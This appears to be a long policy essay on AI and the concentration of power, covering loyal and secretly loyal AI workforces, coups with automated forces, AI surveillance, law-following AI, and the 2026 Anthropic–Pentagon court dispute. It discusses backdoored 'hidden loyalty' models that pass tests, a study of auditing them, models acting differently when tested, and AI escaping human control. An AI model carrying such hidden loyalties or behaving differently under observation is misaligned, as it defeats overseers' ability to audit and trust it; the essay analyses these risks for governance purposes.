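A president or prime minister is best placed to create an openly loyal AI workforce, because they can already decide much about how the government does its work. They could present the change as improving efficiency and obedience to the chain of command. A military officer could do the same within one command, but would then have to stop other units from intervening. A company head could replace the company's own staff but has no police or soldiers. State involvement makes this danger worse because AI would take over jobs that carry the legal power to arrest people or use force. Such replacement is still a long way off.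 According to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, the Pentagon announced a platform in December 2025 to give more than three million military staff, civilian employees and contractors access to generative AI, but people with an AI assistant can still refuse an order.

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if its developers have built it to serve a particular person or group without telling its users. The system would behave normally in tests but serve that person or group when it mattered. The head of an AI company, or a few senior engineers, would have the best opportunity to do this because they control training. A head of state or a military officer would need their help. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, they might also pass the loyalty on without further human involvement.

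Researchers have begun to test whether auditors could find such a loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models of three sizes that researchers trained to favour a particular person or group. Auditors who could only question the models and read their answers seldom found the loyalty. They did better once they knew whom it served, but still missed it in most cases. Checking the training data reliably identified the examples that had planted the loyalty. The researchers created these loyalties for the test, so the result does not show that anyone has done this to a real system.

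State involvement could make hidden loyalties easier or harder to plant. A government can demand to see a supplier's training data, which an ordinary customer can't. But a secret government project that let only its own staff see the data would lose the check that worked best in the experiment.

The third danger is exclusive access to the most capable AI, which could be misused even if the system were not disloyal. People with this access could have the AI plan their strategy, find weaknesses in their opponents' computers or design weapons, while everyone else had to rely on older models. Company heads could do this before releasing a model, and senior officials could do it inside a national project. A military officer would probably need a post in such a project to do the same. Company heads would find it harder if a regulator had access to their unreleased models. Forethought argues against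 merging the companies into one project partly because a merger would make this misuse easier for officials.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also includes foreign enemies among those who might seize power. A cyberattack could disable an automated army or even give the attacker control of its weapons.

Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about AI systems that act on their own, but his doubts also apply fairly well to a company head, who would start without an army too. They apply less well to a president, who already commands one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power does not by itself prove that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one must also explain why the means of correcting an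 abuse would fail.

A person who used AI to take power would also run a serious risk, because an AI with aims of its own could keep the power for itself. In a reply to *AI-enabled coups*, one reader points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI with the coup and could not easily use other people to control it.

### An unlawful order to an automated force

Suppose a president loses an election and, with a month left in office, orders the army to occupy the parliament and detain the winners. By then, AI systems do most of the army's planning and control most of its vehicles and drones. Several things could still stop the president, but most would have to be in place before the order.

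The legislature has the most power over an AI force before it is delivered. It can refuse to pay for a force that lacks safeguards, limit how much of it a single commander can direct, and require that humans fill certain posts. It can also require evidence that the AI will obey the law even when ordered to break it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that such evidence is essential before AI agents receive government power. These checks work badly if the president's party controls the legislature or if the purchase is secret.

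Once the president gives the order, the system might still refuse it. Torges borrows three kinds of protection from the control of nuclear weapons, which also put enormous force in a few hands. One is to authenticate every order, so that the force obeys only its real commanders. This would stop a hacker but not the president, whose order is genuine. Designers could make a president's authority expire automatically at the end of the term, but here that would happen a month too late to block the order.

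Another protection is to limit how much of the force one compromised part can affect. If three separate forces use AI from different suppliers, and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing an order to join a coup, the chance that all three obey is less than 1%, compared with 20% if there is only one supplier. But the chance that at least one obeys is 49%. Dividing the force therefore helps only if a third of it could not take the parliament while the others stood aside. Past coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army waited to see who would win.

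The most relevant protection in this case is a check on the order itself, such as requiring a second person's approval or having the system refuse clearly illegal orders. Torges expects commanders to welcome the first two protections, which keep the force under their control, but to resist this one because it limits what they can do. The US nuclear system also lacks this check on the president. It takes more than one officer to launch a missile, but the president can order a launch alone. In August 1974, as President Nixon's government collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. He had no clear legal authority to do that, and his instruction could work only because the president needed people to carry out a launch order.

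If the AI did refuse, the president could order engineers to retrain it. Yudkowsky expected a military project to do this to an AI that would not fight an unjust war. The power to refuse would then pass from thousands of soldiers to the few engineers who could change the model. They might resign or warn the public, but the president would need only a few willing replacements. Requiring another branch of government to approve any change to the model would delay a president who could not switch to a different model.

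Courts could still declare the order illegal, but they would need someone to enforce the ruling. Workers could also strike, though a strike would have less effect if AI can keep the economy running.

### Mass analysis of lawful data

A leader may not need a coup if the government can find its opponents early and discourage them. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 people, and even more informers. Democracies have had less surveillance partly because of their laws and partly because reading what a government collects takes so many people.

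AI removes much of that practical limit. Phones, bank cards, cameras and social media already record where people go, what they buy and whom they know. Suppose that an analyst needs one working day to combine these records into a profile of one person. Profiling 10 million people in a year would take about 40,000 analysts. If a model could do it for a dollar a person, it would cost $10 million. War already offers an example of the change in speed. Israeli military analysts once identified roughly 50 targets in a year, but with AI they could reportedly identify up to 100 in a single day, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*

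Such a system could still be useful to a ruler if it made mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of those 10 million people, it would produce 100,000 false suspects, far too many for detectives looking for a few terrorists. But a ruler who wanted to scare people away from protests might not mind the errors, because they would make innocent people afraid too.

American law restricts how the government collects information more than how it analyses what it already has. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, but for decades the courts held that people lose much of this protection when they hand information to a bank or telephone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past phone locations. The Court recognised that such records could reveal a person's whole way of life,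 but it called its decision narrow and said it did not consider collection for national security.

The government can also buy data. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required it to get a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but it died in the Senate. Other laws forbid some of the worst abuses. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people use their rights to free speech and assembly, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. It is also illegal for the government to punish people for lawful protest. But people will find it hard to sue if they don't know that an AI profile led to their tax audit or lost permit.

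European law has a similar gap. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition, but it does not apply to systems used only for defence or national security.

A rule that permits any lawful use of AI would therefore permit a great deal of surveillance. The Pentagon demanded that its suppliers let it use their AI for all "lawful purposes", as Savage Minds recounts, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans. A government that built its own model would have no supplier to object. Requiring a warrant to combine records about a person, as well as to collect them, would address the problem more directly.

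### Company power and state power

Keeping AI away from the state would leave it with companies, which could also gain power that nobody can check. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes two ways this could happen. A small group with highly advanced AI could plan a coup, or a government could come to depend on a company's systems for its most important work, which would give the company political power even if nobody had planned it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that ordinary people lose control over their lives whether companies gain power through their advantages in data and computing or states gain it through surveillance and automated administration.

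The East India Company, a private company, governed much of India in the early nineteenth century with an army of more than 200,000 men. Parliament began to regulate it seriously in 1773 but did not take over its territories until 1858, after a huge rebellion. This suggests that a state can bring even a very powerful company under control, though it may take generations. The takeover did not give the people of India a vote, so moving power from a company to a state does not automatically make that power accountable to the people who live under it.

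The democratic argument for state control is that voters can remove a government, courts can overrule it, and a legislature can question its officials and cut their funding. Companies have weaker checks. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees were supporting their leader, but the episode showed how much power they had. They would lose most of that power if AI could do their work.

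Governments are more accountable than companies in ordinary times, when leaders still depend on elections and courts. A self-coup is an attempt to escape those checks, and a head of state already has soldiers and police who could carry it out. The head of a company would first have to use control of computers to gain control of territory, while a state with its own army tried to stop them. A state can therefore do more damage if its checks fail. State regulation of private developers keeps some of the advantages of both state and private control, because companies remain subject to the law and officials do not have sole control of the technology. Those advantages disappear if a company and a government work so closely together that neither has any reason to expose the other.

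### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and his co-authors propose that the law require AI agents in important government roles to refuse to act illegally, whoever gives the order. This is meant to restore the check that human refusal provides. Designers would not have to translate every law into computer code, because AI models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, though they did so imperfectly when the article appeared. In one set of legal tests, GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied rules correctly 82% of the time, but language models recalled the rules correctly only 59% of the time.

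The article gives an example of why suing people afterwards may not be enough. If a prison warden maliciously withholds a prisoner's medicine and permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI warden did the same by deceiving the medical staff, and the law protected the state from being sued, the prisoner would have nobody to sue. The proposal would therefore give AI agents legal duties without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a precedent for this in Spanish law and examines whether developers can make AI obey the law in practice. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a system might follow the law only while it was being tested.

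Governments could avoid the problem by not using AI agents at all. O'Keefe and his co-authors doubt that this would last, because citizens would miss out on better services, foreign rivals might use AI agents anyway, and officials may need AI to supervise other AI. Their proposal is still at an early stage. More than 40 scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they reached a consensus.

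Anthropic wants more from its Claude models than obedience to the law. It trains them using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants them to show. One passage, quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies even if the request comes from Anthropic.

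The main objection to such refusals is that they give the AI's designers a veto over an elected government. Anthropic's unelected staff decide what Claude's constitution means by "illegitimate". *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that calling the document a constitution may obscure who has power over the AI's behaviour and who must answer for it. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* adds that the document is a training tool and creates no legal liability for the company. It also may not cover every government system, because Anthropic wrote it for its "mainline, general-purpose models", as Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

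Some people think it is safer to train AI only to follow instructions. A comment on *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong forum discussion, explains their concern that an AI with long-term moral aims might decide to escape human control for the greater good. An obedient AI would have less reason to escape, but it would also obey a dictator.

The objection that refusals would give an AI's designers a veto over the government is weaker if the AI refuses only clearly illegal orders. An elected legislature wrote the laws, and armies already expect soldiers to refuse such orders. A refusal also obstructs a government less than sabotage would, because officials can still use people or another system, or ask a court to decide. But designers would still influence the result, since many laws are unclear and a president's lawyers can usually argue that an order is legal. The company would have much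 less say if a legislature set the tests and judges reviewed disputed refusals, though it would have a real veto if it alone supplied the whole army and kept its training methods secret.

Requiring an AI to obey the law also offers little protection against a leader who changes the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The Nazis had already arrested many of their opponents, and stormtroopers stood in the hall during the vote. An AI that checked only whether the law had passed might have obeyed it. It could have refused on the grounds that the vote was illegitimate only if somebody had given it a standard of legitimacy that a parliamentary majority could not change.

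## How the United States government used its power over AI developers in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI for two purposes, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal work. Both sides accept most of the facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026).

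### The contract and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

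In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

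### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

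Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require companies to accept government orders and fill them first, and can allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. The government pays for the orders, but deliberately refusing them is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Another part of the act lets officials demand information, and President Biden relied on it for his 2023 order on large training runs.

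Nobody knows whether the act could have forced Anthropic to drop its two limits. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was not one of its products. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the model it already had, without one clause of the contract. An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would have been harder to defend, because it would have required engineers to make something new. Hegseth chose the other threat, so no court has had to decide the question.

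### The ban

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the Pentagon, from offering Claude to its other customers. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law allowed such an order, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

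On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day, relying on two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Most federal agencies began removing Claude before the paperwork was issued, and the Treasury, the State Department and others did so within days of Trump's post. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

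### What the two supply-chain laws allow

Congress wrote both laws to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. They let the government refuse a supplier's products and require contractors to keep those products out of certain government work. Neither law lets officials order a supplier to change its products, though the threat of exclusion can lead it to do so.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
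|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Use against Anthropic | Excluded it from national-security systems | Removed it from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon |
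| Position in early December 2026 | Lin ruled it unlawful on 27 August | An appeals court upheld it on 25 September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures in her case, which did not include the second designation. Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded that the ban still stood, as Breaking Defense reported in *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026).

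### Why the courts disagreed

Lin ruled in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before it acted, and that the 2010 law did not cover the company, because Congress had intended the law for covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

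The Pentagon also followed poor procedure. Its own rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth left this out of his letters, although the Pentagon could have taken the milder step of ending the contract. Lin stressed that it remained free to choose another supplier.

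The DC Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more deferential from the start. In April, with the United States at war with Iran, it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

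In September the court voted two to one to uphold the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He held that the supplier's motive does not matter under the 2018 law. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

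The rulings are compatible on the two statutes. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but he read the newer law as not requiring one. The judges disagreed, however, about why the government acted. The DC Circuit found that the Pentagon removed Anthropic for refusing the contract term, and noted that officials had tolerated the company's advocacy for years. Lin replied to a similar argument that the restrictions had also been in place for years without anyone calling them a security risk.

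The two courts also emphasised different facts about Claude. The two disputed limits were contractual, and Lin found no dispute that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off in battle and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. The DC Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The circuit judges also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic later fixed those problems.

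The experiments on secret loyalties showed that the fear of poisoning has some technical basis. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, but these tests could miss a carefully hidden fault, as they could in any other company's models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI system whose workings are hard to inspect, so its only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

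The appeals court's reading of the law could apply far beyond AI. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Under the ruling, officials could treat that ordinary power as a risk that the company would deny the government access. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, because it appears in the law beside words like "sabotage".

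### The position in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the DC Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. No decision had appeared by early December.

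Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the D.C. Circuit is likely to rehear Anthropic's case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, especially without a count of the rehearing requests the court denied.

For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, but other federal agencies may use it. The rule covers products that contractors use "as part of the performance" of a contract. It is unclear whether that includes an accounting program that has Claude built in, and the National Law Review expects some firms to stop using Anthropic's products altogether to be safe.

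Anthropic survived the ban and raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But Lin had blocked the broadest measures since March, so the share sale is not evidence of how the company would have fared under them. A smaller firm with mostly military customers might not have survived even the narrower ban.

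### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide, within the law, how the country fights, and that a supplier has no right to add its own rules. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national-security emergency. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception, but a commander under attack could hardly wait for an answer.

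Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier taking on essential military work while keeping control over some lawful uses, because the military then cannot be sure what it has bought.

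This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason for a designation meant to deal with sabotage, since Anthropic had disclosed its limits and offered to help with the switch. Hegseth also undercut his claim that the company was seizing a veto when he said that he had many other suppliers. The claim would be much stronger if Claude were the only adequate model. However, Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts CNBC's reporting that the Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks collapsed. This suggests that replacing it quickly was hard.

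Anthropic's two limits need separate defences. The limit on autonomous weapons was mainly a judgement about reliability, like a manufacturer's load limit for a crane. The Pentagon could test that judgement, and a better model might make the limit unnecessary. The limit on surveillance concerns the rights of the people under surveillance, so it would still matter if Claude never made a mistake. With this limit, Anthropic was trying to fill the gap in American law on analysing data that the government already holds. Congress has a much better claim than a company to fill it, but had not done so when the Pentagon asked for Anthropic's help.

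Michael later described the dispute more broadly, saying on 20 November that Anthropic would not let the military use its software to manage battles or develop weapons. In the negotiations Lin describes, the company had agreed to give up most of its restrictions and insisted on keeping only two.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and said the contract also reflected existing law and policy on surveillance and on human responsibility for the use of force. After criticism, it announced extra wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's reported safeguards as "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a limit that only repeats the law does leave the government free to do anything the law doesn't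 prohibit.

Under Hegseth's January order, any company signing a new AI contract with the Pentagon should expect the same clause. One supplier's refusal achieves little as long as others of similar quality will agree. Competition therefore protects the government from a company's veto, but it also makes each company less able to check the government's power.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's rivals, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, in their personal capacities. A group of retired senior officers and former service secretaries also filed a brief supporting the company. As evidence that AI researchers will oppose their government over military work, the employees' brief is stronger than a survey answer, though signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

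The government also kept trying to work with Anthropic even while punishing the company, which it had called a threat. Officials seem to have wanted access to the most capable model. In April, White House officials discussed cooperation on that model, Mythos, and the NSA reportedly began using it. In May, Michael called Mythos a "separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

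### Voluntary reviews, shares and the White House Accord

Most of the government's other steps in 2026 relied on consent. Trump's executive order of 2 June provides for voluntary government review of AI models before their release, though developers that hope for federal contracts may not feel free to decline after seeing what happened to Anthropic. On 5 June Trump signed a national-security directive. Such directives bind the departments that answer to the president, and they affect companies through the contracts and security rules those departments write.

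On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might still pursue a firm that lied about passing an audit.

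Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton's existing office coordinates the intelligence agencies and has no general power to license AI models or fine their makers. Unless Congress gives the Force its own powers, the Force will have to rely on those of other parts of the government. The choice of an intelligence chief also suggests that much of the Force's work will be secret.

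Government ownership of shares in AI developers would be a bigger change. Altman reportedly suggested a 5% stake, and Sanders's bill would take a 50% stake as a tax. The administration got its earlier stakes when companies needed something from it. It paid for its Intel shares largely with grants that Congress had already approved, and it required a special share in US Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the firm. AI developers need electricity, permits and access to foreign markets, so officials could bargain with them in the same way.

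| Step | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban under the 2018 supply-chain law | The Pentagon and its contractors | Pentagon contracting officials | Customer |
| Defense Production Act order (only threatened) | The company | Prosecutors and courts | Director |
| Executive order of 2 June | No developer | Nobody, if a developer declines | Voluntary reviewer |
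| Directive of 5 June | Federal departments | The president | Manager of its own departments |
| White House Accord | Nobody in law | The companies' own boards and auditors | Adviser |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nobody by itself | Existing agencies, under their own laws | Coordinator |
| Sanders's bill | AI companies, if it passes | The federal government | Part-owner |

### Whether this amounts to soft nationalisation

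By December 2026 the US government had not gained enough control over AI companies to amount to soft nationalisation. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, sold shares to the public and continued training new models. The temporary restriction on Fable 5 was the clearest case of officials overriding a developer's decision about access.

But the government did try to do more than an ordinary customer, who buys elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's terms. Hegseth tried to make thousands of other companies stop buying from Anthropic too, which would have given him great influence over how it treated all its customers. Lin's ruling stopped that attempt. The DC Circuit's ruling leaves the government a narrower version of the same threat, so a developer that wants military business now has a strong reason to agree to the government's terms before officials use it.

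The dispute also partly tests Yudkowsky's 2002 prediction that a military project would override an AI that refused to fight. In this case the company refused, rather than the AI, and officials threatened to compel the company, then moved to replace it. They treated the company's doubts about reliability as disloyalty, which is close to what Yudkowsky feared. As far as anyone knows, they did not retrain Claude themselves.

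One dispute under one administration cannot show how states generally behave. Another president might have ended the contract quietly, and a government with fewer suppliers to choose from might have compromised. The case is public only because Anthropic refused and then sued. If other companies gave in privately, they left no court record, so it is impossible to tell how often such pressure works.

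The government is using its supply-chain powers more often. It has also restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, see this as a sign that these powers are growing in importance. A Chinese company is much closer to the kind of supplier Congress had in mind. If the September ruling stands, later administrations will be able to use the 2018 law against an American firm that openly refuses to help with surveillance of Americans, as well as against a foreign firm that might hide a fault in its model.

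## Whether the United States and China are racing to AGI

The contract clause that Anthropic refused is part of a Pentagon strategy for winning what Defense Secretary Hegseth calls a race in military AI. A race to put AI into an army and a trade dispute over chips are both different from a race to AGI. A state is racing to AGI only if it puts reaching AGI quickly ahead of revenue, safety and independence from foreign suppliers when they conflict. Choices that require a government to give something up are better evidence of this than speeches.

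| Sign | What would suggest a race to AGI | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Large public funds for training frontier models | Spending on drones, chips or office software |
| Computing | The state takes chips or electricity from other users for one AGI effort | Subsidised computing for scientists and small firms |
| Secrecy orders | Officials classify the leading developers' research | Protection of military data |
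| Recruitment | The state draws top researchers into one project | Ordinary hiring, or fear of losing talent abroad |
| Safety rules | Officials waive a known safeguard to reach AGI sooner | Impatience with slow purchasing |

Companies can race each other to AGI while their governments want something else, so a developer's ambitions are weak evidence of a state's.

### The Pentagon's strategy

Hegseth issued the strategy on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He ordered seven projects, each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months. In one, combat units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another develops AI agents to help commanders with tasks from planning a campaign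 to carrying out a strike.

Several of Hegseth's orders put speed ahead of other aims. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and his list of possible obstacles includes testing and certification. He told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, and may have meant agreement between offices rather than AI that pursues its developers' aims. Either way, he was willing to accept more mistakes for speed.

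Hegseth wants the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly, but his memorandum never mentions AGI. The phrase "AI arms race" appears once, in an instruction to build systems whose parts the Pentagon can replace quickly. He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, so the Pentagon would still wait for companies to finish them. He also prefers competition between small teams to central planning, which is the opposite of a merged national project. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* also treats the strategy, and the Pentagon's plan to put commercial models such as Grok on its networks, as a commitment to rapid adoption.

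The memorandum's race language is therefore weak evidence that the United States is racing to AGI. Suppose that 90% of governments racing to AGI would talk this way about military AI, but so would 70% of governments that only wanted better weapons and faster paperwork. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the United States was racing to AGI should raise that estimate to only about 24% after reading the memorandum.

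### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission looks more like a state AI project. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He told the department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train scientific models on it, and build AI agents to test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 challenges, in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. By the end of 2025 it had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

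The order does not set AGI as a goal and does not itself provide any money. Spending the same share of national output on Genesis as the government spent on the Manhattan Project in 1944 would cost more than $100 billion a year.

The platform could still become important to AGI, because agents that automate fusion research might also help automate AI research. Hegseth's memorandum also commits the Pentagon to supporting and using the platform. If the president reserved the Energy Department's computers for training one general-purpose model, that would be much stronger evidence of a race than anything in the 2025 order.

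### Controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In November 2026 it extended the controls to remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre in another country instead of importing the chips. The controls are consistent with both a race to AGI and ordinary military competition, because slowing a rival would help the United States in either.

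Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to the maximum power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 750 of these chips would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which Biden's order made developers notify the government. The limit therefore leaves room for modest business use but not for training a frontier model. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so the government seems to have been more worried about Chinese AI models than about Chinese internet companies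 in general.

Yet the government still lets China buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence, which is an odd choice for a state that put AGI first. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that officials were split over whether to issue it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule appeared amid predictions that Congress would examine the administration's chip policy closely. Given these disagreements, the rule may not reflect a single strategy.

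### The developers' calls to slow down

In September 2026 some employees of frontier AI developers called for a slower pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Dario Amodei proposed that developers pace their work, with coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. Nobody in a pure race would want a slower pace, but in the trust dilemma that some modellers prefer, developers would keep racing while sincerely wishing that everyone would slow down. Amodei also runs one of the leading companies, which might benefit if its competitors had to wait.

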